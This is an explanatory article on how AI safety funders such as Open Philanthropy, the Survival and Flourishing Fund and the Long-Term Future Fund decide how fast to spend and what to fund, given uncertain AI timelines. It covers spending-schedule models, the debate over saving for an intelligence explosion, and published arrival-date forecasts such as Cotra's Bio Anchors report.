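# How AI safety funders have described allocating money across short and long AI timelines

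## The funders and the choice they face

AI safety funders are the foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled donor funds that pay for work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Their grants support technical research on controlling AI systems, policy institutes, and courses and fellowships that bring new people into the field. Few philanthropists were interested in the subject when Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, began making grants in 2015. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

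All of these funders have to choose what to pay for without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. A timeline is a belief about that date, best stated as a probability distribution, which gives the chance of arrival by each year. People with short timelines expect advanced AI within a few years, and people with long timelines expect it after a decade or more. Open Philanthropy uses the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasters instead use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which they define in different ways.

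### Why the arrival date matters

A grant's payoff delay is the time between the payment and the point at which the work can affect how people build or govern AI. For a five-year doctoral fellowship, the delay is at least five years, so if transformative AI arrives in three, the thesis will be unfinished. An emergency policy project, such as a think tank drafting rules for a government to adopt within months, has the opposite weakness. If transformative AI is thirty years away, the officials who wanted the rules will have retired by then, and the rules may describe machines that nobody builds any more.

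*Timelines to what?*, an essay on using forecasts in career decisions, gives a numerical example of such a case. Someone is considering a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year than going straight into an entry-level policy job, but the advantage would vanish after 2036. They would give up two years of work and gain the equivalent of 0.4 years of work in each of the eight years from 2029 to 2036, or 3.2 years in all. The degree is therefore worthwhile if every year counts equally. If nothing they do after 2033 can matter, the gain falls to two years and they only break even. With any earlier cut-off, the degree is a net loss. The essay proposes weighting each year by how much the decisions made in it matter, adjusted for the person's leverage over those decisions.

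A real grant shows how long the delay can be. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project at Stanford that became MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, of around 100 scholars each, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If transformative AI had arrived two or three years after the grant, almost none of those people would have been in place. Berger chose MATS as an example because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how a typical grant turns out, but it does suggest that funders of training programmes have to wait years for results.

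Funders don't know when AI will arrive, so they can't simply match their grants to a date. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people may underinvest in scenarios where AI comes soon, which are relatively unlikely but which nobody will have time to address later. If AI comes late, more people will have joined the effort and can do much of the remaining work.

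Some work for the long-timeline case is worth funding now. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), listed kinds of work that are worth more the earlier they happen, including correcting a mistaken course and training people. A university degree is more useful early in a career than near the end, because there are more years left to use it. By the same reasoning, a funder who expects transformative AI in 2060 still has a reason to pay for fellowships now. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* concluded that deep uncertainty about the date matters for an individual's choices and even more for the whole community's portfolio of work. One person can hardly do a doctorate and an emergency policy job at once, but a funder can pay for both and has to decide how much of this year's budget goes to each.

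### Three decisions that a timeline can affect

AI timelines affect how fast funders should spend, which kinds of work they should fund, and how quickly they should answer applicants. Funders can change any one of these without changing the others, and much of the confusion about what they believe comes from treating the three as one decision.

The spending rate is the share of a funder's available money that it gives away in a year. The basic argument for front-loading, which means spending more in the near years than an even schedule would, is that money left unspent when transformative AI arrives may achieve little. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that timelines had seemingly shortened, and described as "central (and open)" the question of whether to advise its main donor to spend "significantly faster". It added that the answer depended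 in large part on whether staff could find projects able to absorb the money quickly and still use it well.

Funders choose among kinds of work mostly by how soon each produces results. Capacity building, their term for grants that bring people and organisations into a field, is slow, while work such as testing models that companies are about to release is quick. Funders usually support both. Berger and Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president, describe the organisation's approach in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They write that society has to build the new fields of AI safety and security "on a deadline". The ways they list to do so include support for graduate study, one of the slowest forms of capacity building.

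Slow grant decisions matter more when timelines are short. A grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second of the main funders, takes six to eight months from announcement to recommendations, and six months is a sixth of a three-year timeline but a small part of a thirty-year one. The fund also runs a faster scheme, Speculation Grants, under which most organisations receive their money within a month of approval. Coefficient Giving changed its approval process in 2025 so that its technical safety team could move faster on one large call for proposals. Funders also have reasons to decide quickly that are unrelated to AI. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) explains that the new fund aims to reply quickly because applicants have rent to pay and may take a safer job or start a doctorate if they wait too long.

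In the same announcement, the fund argues for front-loading its spending because it expects a wave of donations from people enriched by AI companies, and because organisations take time to build. It reasons that someone must make small grants now if there are to be organisations able to use large ones later. An outsider could easily mistake this for a bet on short timelines, but the fund is proposing to spend quickly on work that produces results slowly.

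### Whose money it is and who decides

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Tuna chairs the organisation, and in the early years the donors were closely involved in individual decisions. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, mentions that programme officers had to take even small or urgent grants to Tuna and to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Tuna now describes hiring grantmakers with deep expertise and trusting their judgement, in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with a Stanford University centre for the study of philanthropy. Other donors supplied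 about 15% of the money in 2024, and their share has grown since, but Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune accounts for most of the $7 billion given so far. The organisation also works on malaria, farm animals and housing policy, and some of its budget decisions cover these causes and AI together, so the spending rate for AI safety depends partly on how grantmakers rate everything else.

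The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers. That money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who helped create Skype. Tallinn has remained the main source of funds, although the 2026 round also lists Moskovitz. The fund calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects applications and publishes recommendations while other bodies pay the grants. Tallinn sets out philanthropic priorities, but a changing panel of evaluators known as Recommenders chooses the grantees and sometimes goes outside those priorities. An algorithm turns their scores into grants, a method called the S-process. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, there were twelve Recommenders in 2025, three of whom chose to stay anonymous.

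The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller and pooled gifts from many donors, who left the choice of grants to its managers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, started it in 2017 as the "Far Future" part of a scheme called EA Funds. Its first manager was Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, and the centre's trustees had to approve each of his recommendations. By 2020 five volunteer managers made the recommendations. The fund deliberately used part-timers, on the theory that people who spend most of their week on research or on running organisations judge such work better than full-time grantmakers do. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, before its managers closed it in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives their reasons: other funders had moved into the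 area, the managers had better uses for their time, and many of the grants they liked best were legally awkward for the parent charity. About a quarter of the remaining money, some $0.9 million, went to seed its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* dates to August 2026.

These funders are not fully independent of one another. The Long-Term Future Fund's first manager came from Open Philanthropy. In 2021 the fund applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for between $1 million and $1.5 million to fill a gap in its own budget, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers planned to distribute much of the balance through a new platform that runs on the S-process. If two of these funders favour the same kind of work, the same few people may have made both judgements.

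### What counts as evidence

A published probability is the most explicit record of what a funder, or someone who works for one, believed about timelines, but it doesn't determine how the funder should divide its budget. Given a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, one grantmaker might build an emergency programme because nobody else is preparing for that possibility, while another might fund doctorates because there will probably be time for them.

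Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns across its funds. An extra dollar should do roughly as much good in any of them, and where it doesn't, money should move to the better use. This stated rule doesn't mention timelines. They affect it only through someone's estimate of what a dollar will achieve, which may never be published.

A programme's design can also imply a time horizon. A funder that offers one-year fellowships, or sets a date by which a pot of money must be spent, has made a commitment that outsiders can check. Grants are the firmest facts but the hardest to interpret. The 2019 grant to what later became MATS is consistent with a belief in long timelines, but equally with a belief that the field needed people whatever the timeline. If a funder never said how it weighted short and long timelines, readers can't infer the weighting from a list of its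 grants.

Personal forecasts need the most care because they are vivid and widely quoted. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had moved her median date for transformative AI, the year by which she gave it a 50% chance of existing, from 2050 to 2040. Her new estimate did not commit her colleagues or the donors to anything, and it came with no statement about what share of the money should shift in response. Cotra later ran the organisation's technical safety grantmaking, gave that up in 2024 to concentrate on the possibility of transformative AI within a few years, and left in 2025. The programme continued under someone else.

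Open Philanthropy's own accounts sometimes blur the line between one person's forecast and the organisation's. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote, "I believe there is a nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within twenty years, and put it at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy kept the "I" when it quoted the passage in 2025, but Berger and Oehlsen give the same figure as something "we estimated". The plural is not unreasonable, since Karnofsky spoke with a co-founder's authority, but Karnofsky did not claim in that passage that the staff had agreed on a number. In his 2026 letter, Berger separates his own view from the organisation's policy. He admits that the forecasts of people with short timelines have proved much more accurate than his own, and says continued fast progress now looks to him like the default. The organisation's policy is a "diversified approach" that spreads its funding across many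 possible futures.

Grants can reflect beliefs that the donor does not share. Tuna told Stanford PACS that when the AI grants began in 2015, the time when any of it would matter "seemed distant", and that she did not fully feel her colleagues' urgency. The grants went ahead because she trusted those who did. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the donor is further removed from the decisions, since the panel changes from round to round and the fund says that results vary with who reviews the applications. Its grants could shift from one year to the next towards work meant to produce results soon, without any change in Tallinn's timeline.

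## Models of how fast to spend when the arrival date is uncertain

A donor spreading money over several years can start by moving money between years until the last dollar spent in each does equal good. If the last dollar spent in 2027 would do more good than the last dollar spent in 2030, the donor should move a dollar from the 2030 budget to 2027. Each transfer uses up a good opportunity in 2027 and leaves one unfunded in 2030, so the gap narrows until moving more money would do no further good. Coefficient Giving applies the same reasoning to causes instead of years through its policy of equalising marginal returns across its funds.

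For AI safety, the rule needs two adjustments. First, money the donor holds back earns a return, so a dollar today should be compared with what that dollar will have become by 2030. Second, transformative AI may arrive before the money is spent. If there is a 50% chance that it will exist by 2030, and grants made after its arrival achieve nothing, then money set aside for 2030 is worth half as much as it would be if AI were certain to arrive later.

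In an online exchange about Open Philanthropy, one participant used the rule to argue that the value of the organisation's last AI safety dollar should not vary much from year to year. If staff thought that dollar would do more good in 2025 than in 2029, they would move money forward, so anyone who expects its value to fall over time is implying that staff have made a mistake. Another participant replied that Open Philanthropy seemed, from the outside, short of people to make technical AI grants. A funder in that position may be unable to spend more money well this year, even if it knows that money would do more good now. Outside donors who find good projects now may therefore do more good than they could once the organisation has hired. The first participant answered that hiring is a form of spending and should follow the same rule. That is true in principle, but grantmakers take time to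 recruit and train, so a funder can't quickly make up for not having hired earlier. Open Philanthropy raised a similar difficulty itself in 2025, when it was considering whether to spend faster.

### Equal yearly giving until an unknown date

Using the rule to get a number requires an estimate of how much good the last dollar will do in each future year. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, uses a model that does not need this estimate. He had put money from a startup job into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money already committed to charity until the donor picks the recipients, and wanted to know what percentage to give each year. His model assumes that the money stops mattering at the "singularity", a sudden transformation of the world by AI, and that a donor who knew the date would give the same amount every year until then. He chose equal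 amounts because early gifts can have compounding effects while later gifts benefit from better information, and he was unsure which advantage was larger.

If the singularity is five years away, the donor gives 20% of the starting sum each year. If it is ten years away, the donor gives 10% each year. When the two dates are equally likely, Dickens puts half the money on each schedule, so the donor gives 15% a year for the first five years and, if the singularity has not happened by then, 5% a year for the next five.

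The same rule works for a full probability distribution. Let p(t) be the probability that the singularity comes in year t, and let N be the last year that the model covers. The share of the starting money to give in year T is then:

share(T) = p(T)/T + p(T+1)/(T+1) + … + p(N)/N

Yearly spending is a sum of plans, one for each possible arrival date, weighted by the probability of that date. The plan for arrival in t years spends 1/t of the money each year and drops out of the sum once its date has passed.

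Dickens tried two distributions for the arrival date, both with a median of seven years. One was log-normal, which makes half the median as likely as double the median. The other was a Pareto distribution, which puts more weight on very long timelines, and for that one he ruled out arrival in the first three years. Under both, a donor would give about 20% at the start and smaller amounts later. A donor who was certain of a date seven years away would give only about 14% a year. He advises recalculating before every gift, because the probabilities change as time passes without a singularity.

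Uncertainty matters more when the possible dates are further apart. To illustrate the rule with numbers that are not from Dickens, suppose a donor puts 50% on AI arriving in 5 years and 50% on it arriving in 20. The first-year share is 0.5 × 1/5 + 0.5 × 1/20 = 12.5%. A donor who planned only for the mean date, 12.5 years away, would give 1/12.5, or 8%. If AI arrived at the end of the fifth year, the second donor would still have 60% of the money, compared with 37.5% for the first.

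The gap arises because the yearly amount is one divided by the number of years, and that fraction changes much faster at short dates than at long ones. Moving the date from 12.5 years to 5 raises the yearly amount by 12 percentage points, from 8% to 20%, while moving it to 20 years lowers the amount by only 3 points, to 5%. The average of the 5-year and 20-year plans is therefore well above the 8% for the average date.

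Part of this effect comes from Dickens's decision to split the money between plans. Suppose the donor instead applies the equal-good rule to the same two dates, and that doubling a year's budget always adds the same amount of good. The first five years are certain to count and the next fifteen have an even chance of counting, so the donor should spend half as much in each of the later years. That means spending 8% of the money a year for the first five years and 4% a year afterwards. Planning around the mean date also gives 8% for the first year. The donor should start above 8% if returns diminish more slowly than assumed here, and below 8% if they diminish faster. Uncertainty about the date is therefore a reason to spend faster only if the funder can use a bigger budget well in a single year, which is harder with too few grantmakers.

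Dickens admits that he used equal giving in place of a proper model of the trade-off between early and late gifts. He also left out investment returns, mixtures of several distributions, and the possibility of a slow takeoff, in which AI would change the world gradually and money would not become useless after a single date. He did not think any of these was worth the added complexity.

The model also leaves out other donors. Peter McCluskey commented that his own giving depends heavily on expecting other people to give more as their wealth and awareness of AI grow. Other people's giving had affected the results in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020), a set of simple models that did not strongly favour either option. Giving later looked better with no outside spending and no growth in the movement, and faster growth in either strengthened the case for giving now. *How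 Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) tied the question to AI timelines and treated all donors to AI safety research as one. It set their spending once a decade because yearly choices would have given the software too many variables, but steps that long are of little use to someone who expects AI within ten years.

### A model of the whole field's money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also imagined a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk, but calculated a spending schedule in continuous time. The funder wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. It can save its money, pay for safety research, or pay for influence over AI development, for instance by getting laws passed.

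In the model, savings grow by 20% a year at first, because the wealth committed to effective altruism had been growing faster than the markets, and growth then slows towards 8.5%. Spending has steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget produces 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more new influence. Influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

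The accumulated research and influence together determine the chance of success if AGI arrives. The relationship is an S-shaped curve: the first efforts change the odds very little, later ones change them a lot, and the last ones again very little. The quantity that the funder maximises is

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it does, and d is a yearly discount of 2% for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. A computer searches for the schedule with the highest U, though it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

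Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrived immediately, it would have a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

| Median arrival date | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
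| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The text gives slightly different figures in places for the hard cases, but the pattern is the same. When timelines are short, fast spending is best at every level of difficulty. Greater difficulty favors slower spending if timelines are long and faster spending if they are short. A funder with decades to solve a hard problem starts on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a little money achieves almost nothing, so it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. With a median arrival date of 2030, a funder doesn't have time to save first.

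They estimated the actual spending rate at 3% or less. For Open Philanthropy, they divided the $80 million it spent on AI risk in 2021 by the share of its $17.8 billion that they thought was meant for AI. They guessed that this share was at least one sixth, which gave a rate of at most 2.6%. If the true share were a twelfth, the rate would be above 5%, as high as the model's lowest recommendation.

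The best schedule's advantage over spending a constant 4% a year varies widely. It raised U by 39% with a median arrival date of 2030 and medium difficulty, but by less than 2% with a median of 2050 and a hard problem. These are relative gains, so a 39% improvement on a 10% chance of success would bring it to about 14%.

The recommended spending rates depend on about 40 inputs that the user can set. Cook supplied the estimates and wrote that each had received at least five minutes' thought, "sometimes no more". A higher discount rate, a larger starting fortune and returns that diminish less steeply all raise the recommended rate. Slower growth in the funder's wealth lowers it, though it remains above the community's actual rate. The starting fortune was $4 billion, based on an estimate that donors in the movement had $32.3 billion in total. More than half of the $32.3 billion belonged to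 Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the model came out.

Cook then replaced the single guesses with ranges for nearly every input and looked for spending rates that did well across all of them. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. The best plan with one change of rate was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook warned that these results came from few samples. They still support spending more than 3%, but they are far below 35%. A funder unsure of its inputs would do better to start from these results than from the table.

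Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of research that the funder doesn't pay for, which matters most if timelines are long. They also held returns constant over time, though they noted that funders had too little capacity to vet applications and too few projects able to take large sums, and that grants made now could ease both shortages. In a second version of their model, which separated building up resources from using them, the heaviest use came after the single most likely arrival date. A reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether this was a "reductio against the model", and also found the 2% discount for other catastrophes far too high. Cook and Corlouer explained that use peaked late because resources were growing faster than the probability of arrival was falling, which made waiting still worthwhile.

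Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the main model to estimate how much a better forecast would help a funder. A funder that was almost certain of medium timelines gained 40% by coming to believe in short ones and changing its spending to match. A funder that changed its mind in the other direction gained 20%. With these inputs, a funder loses more by overlooking short timelines than by wrongly believing in them.

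Cook and Corlouer published their model as a notebook where philanthropists could enter their own numbers, but they don't report that any funder has done so. Dickens built his model for his own use. No foundation or pooled fund is known to have set its AI safety budget with either model.

### Saving for a period of rapid AI progress

Dickens treats the arrival of AI as the end of useful giving. Cook and Corlouer's model can include a short "fire alarm" period before AGI arrives, when the funder knows it is coming and can spend some of its remaining money. Six months' warning, with 10% of the money spent then, raised U by 36%, and a year's warning with 20% spent raised it by 56%. Adding the alarm also raised the recommended spending rate, so it gave the funder no reason to hold money back. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, expects the period of fastest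 AI progress to be the best time to give.

The economist Philip Trammell made an older case for waiting, unrelated to AI, under the name "patient philanthropy", the idea behind the Patient Philanthropy Fund. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* illustrates it with $1,000 that grows at 5% a year into $17 million after two centuries. That sum would come too late for a donor who expects transformative AI within ten years. MacAskill's argument for waiting requires a delay of only a few years, and it depends on AI arriving soon.

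In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson, MacAskill argues that most philanthropic money should be spent during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. He thinks a philanthropist who takes this prospect seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10-fold to 100-fold, because markets do not seem to have priced it in. He also argues that charities struggle to grow today because they can't hire good people quickly, and that AI systems able to fully replace human workers would remove that limit. Donors could direct AI systems to work on defences against pandemics or on understanding how AI functions, and those who adapted faster than large institutions would find what he calls "crazy philanthropic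 bargains". If he is right, the shortage of grantmakers that keeps a funder from evening out its returns today is a reason to wait.

MacAskill still sees good opportunities to give now, worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He expects that grants that prepare donors to give more, and faster, at the crucial time will often look best. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. To guard against donors' values changing while they save, he suggests they could irrevocably give the money to independent foundations.

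Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replied a week later on behalf of Manifund, a platform that passes donors' money to charitable projects. According to the reply, MacAskill had estimated in an unpublished draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks 30% to 50% would be better. Spread evenly, MacAskill's estimate comes to about 1.5% a year and Carol N's proposal to 9% to 15%. The 1.5% rate is lower than the actual rate that Cook and Corlouer thought too slow. Manifund could benefit from faster spending, since it distributes money now and one of Carol N's suggestions is to give $100 million to its own grantmaking scheme.

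Carol N's first argument is that other people's giving will grow even faster than the investments. Future donors who believe in rapid AI progress already hold AI shares, many of them in Anthropic and OpenAI, which they can't yet easily sell. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others have yet to give will also have grown tenfold, and the donor's share will be 1%. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* gives a lower estimate of about $40 billion a year, which it calls highly uncertain, but the share would still be only 2.5%. The argument depends, though, on a donor's impact being proportional to that share. If AI workers multiply the number of projects worth funding, as MacAskill expects, a small share of a very large total could do a great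 deal of good.

Investment returns are also in dispute. When a reader told Dickens to expect 50% to 100% a year from funds that bet on AI, he answered that he generally assumes 5% after inflation. He pointed out that shares that have done very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and that if everyone can see a bet has paid off, the price should already reflect that. In the comments under the Manifund version of the reply, one participant defended MacAskill's premise by naming Anthropic and Nvidia as obvious investments for anyone who had expected rapid AI progress. Another, who owned as many such shares as possible, objected that this was very different from treating their future returns as known. MacAskill's case depends both on high returns and on the money still being useful when the donor spends it.

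The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a commenter quoted under the reply, argues against saving money for an intelligence explosion. By then, he says, people will be dead or will already have lost, or else they will be winning and money will be abundant, so anyone who expects an explosion soon should spend as fast as possible to make it go well. Carol N suggested that he and MacAskill disagree because they have different aims. MacAskill believes that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so steering towards the best of them matters more than preventing extinction, and how to steer may be clearer once the explosion has begun. A funder who cares mostly about preventing catastrophe has much less reason to save.

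MacAskill also suggests that donors could have "some aligned AI" run a foundation. Carol N objects that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, comes close to letting AI take over. A donor can safely delegate to an aligned AI only if someone has already solved enough of the alignment problem, and that work needs funding beforehand.

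Carol N's remaining argument is that new organisations and donors need calendar time to develop, so early grants let them start sooner. Organisations have to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and win legitimacy with outsiders. Donors have to make grants, see which ones worked and adjust, and Carol N doubts that people who jump from small grants to huge ones do it well. The slow growth of the training programme MATS fits this account, although MATS grew with human staff and can't show how long the same growth would take with AI workers. MacAskill shares the worry, and says his whole line of reasoning might fail if giving well on a large scale depends on real-world lessons that come one after another, because no amount of AI labour could then speed them up.

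## The arrival dates that funders published

To use any of these models, a donor has to supply a probability for each possible arrival date. Open Philanthropy staff published several such forecasts between 2016 and 2022, as did the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The forecasters defined the AI in question differently, so two figures for the same year are not always comparable. Only some explained how an earlier or later date would change their grants.

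### Open Philanthropy's first estimate

In May 2016, as Open Philanthropy prepared to make AI a major priority, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). He was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. He gave no median arrival date, so his estimate is consistent with expecting transformative AI by 2045 or only after 2100.

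Karnofsky thought the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions left too much to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that causes a change on that scale. It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could cause such a change. AI could therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities, which is one reason he thought transformative AI could come before AGI.

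Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys and trends in his estimate. The survey he found most useful had asked prominent AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing the kinds of reasoning that AI still couldn't do, and nothing on the list clearly needed many breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Karnofsky admitted that all three were close friends and not a representative sample. Since he based his estimate largely on private conversations, he didn't expect it to convince outsiders.

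Karnofsky wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a less prominent one. He repeated the point in a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He did not use the estimate to choose between quick and slow projects within AI safety. Open Philanthropy restated the figure in a later note on what it meant by "transformative AI", and acknowledged that the view was "very contentious".

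### From computation to dates

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did most of the work on a far more detailed forecast between May 2019 and July 2020. Cotra (2020) released it for comment that September as *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked readers not to spread its key graphics on social media, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view". People usually call the report "Bio Anchors" because it uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation training a transformative AI model would take. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

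She explained the method in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. It starts from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a computer would need to perform about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second to match a human brain. The estimate allows between one and ten operations each time a synapse, a connection between brain cells, passes on a signal, which happens about once a second. A brain cell may also do complicated things internally, but synapses outnumber cells about a thousand to one, so cells would account for most of the total only if each did more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse.

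Cotra next estimated how large a transformative model would have to be compared with a brain. She thought it could be somewhat less capable than a person, which would cut the required size by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Eyes, for example, have a higher resolution than cameras and take less energy to make. She thought AI in 2020 was about a hundred times less efficient than evolution's designs, so her median estimate was a model ten times the size of the brain.

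Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a second, and larger models need more training data. The computation needed for training also depends on how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked almost at once, but a model learning new skills might have to work for hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and each attempt would use computation. Three of Cotra's six "anchors" assume short, medium and long waits for feedback, and their estimates of training computation range from roughly 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

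The other three anchors are based on the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, the computation evolution needed to produce humans, and the amount of information in the human genome. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. The resulting distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

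To get from computation to dates, Cotra forecast three trends: how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much a developer would be willing to spend on one training run. The probability that someone can afford to train a transformative model by year Y is then:

P(Y) = probability that C(Y) ≤ S(Y) × F(Y)

C(Y) is the number of operations required with that year's algorithms, S(Y) is the largest sum anyone will spend on a training run, and F(Y) is the number of operations that a dollar buys.

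Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that this number would double about every two and a half years. For illustration, using budgets that are not Cotra's, $1 billion would have bought 10^26 operations in 2020, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^31 at the bottom of the range for the three brain-sized anchors. By 2050 a dollar would buy about 4,000 times as much, so $100 billion would buy 4 × 10^31 operations, enough for a model that needs 10^31 even if algorithms had not improved. The probability of arrival by 2050 includes all the probability that Cotra placed on requirements below the affordable amount.

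Cotra's best guesses for the inputs gave an 18% chance by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* sets out her alternative inputs, which change the results a great deal. Conservative inputs lower the chance by 2036 to 2% and move the median arrival date to 2090, while aggressive inputs raise the chance to 45% and move the median to 2040. Her overall view in 2020 was close to the best guess, with about 15% by 2036 and a median of around 2050.

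She used the date when training a transformative model would become affordable as a stand-in for the date when transformative AI would arrive, but the two could differ. Several specialised systems might transform the economy before anyone could train a single model able to do it. Developers might also have enough computation but lack the data or the training environments. Cotra thought these complications added less uncertainty than the 22 orders of magnitude already in the model. She also didn't model events that could halt AI research. One reader of her later work objected that governments can easily control chip factories, and that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that ignored regulation would look bad in hindsight.

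### Why a grantmaker wanted the forecast

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for the report, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra told Filan that decisions depended most on whether there was a compelling case that the chance of arrival within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent. If there was, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk relative to other existential risks, and more into existential risks relative to its other causes.

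Open Philanthropy would also fund more specific work if transformative AI was likely to come within 20 years, because there was then a good chance that grantmakers already knew which institutions would build it and what kind of system it would be. They could fund research on that kind of system and advocacy aimed at those institutions. A well-argued forecast would also help Open Philanthropy persuade other people to join the work, whereas a vague sense that AI might come soon would not.

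Filan asked what would change if there were a plausible case for arrival in 40 to 80 years but none for the next 30. Cotra answered that this would change Open Philanthropy's priorities more than a finding of shorter timelines would. Work with high-school students would become more attractive, as would long efforts to influence political parties and broad education in rationality and effective altruism, which might take a generation to have an effect. Staff would talk much less about AI, because they would need to reach the parents of future AI researchers rather than the doctoral students of 2021.

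Cotra gave the clearest account from these years of how an arrival date would change the kind of work Open Philanthropy funded. She gave the direction of each change but no amounts. She also said that the organisation had been betting on a plausible case for AI within 10 to 20 years before she did the research, so the report mostly supported a decision the organisation had already made.

### Two more forecasts in 2021

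Karnofsky returned to the subject in 2021 on his personal blog, Cold Takes. His new definition focused on AI that could essentially automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which he called PASTA. *Forecasting Transformative AI* summarises Cotra's method for lay readers and describes it as the most informative forecast he had found. Drawing on Cotra's report and several others, he estimated a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The 2036 figure is close to the one he gave in 2016, but he had not given a rough median then.

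Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, based his forecast on how long other ambitious technologies had taken and how fast the inputs to AI research were growing. He set aside almost everything else known about AI. His method gave AGI, meaning AI able to do almost any intellectual task at human level, an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

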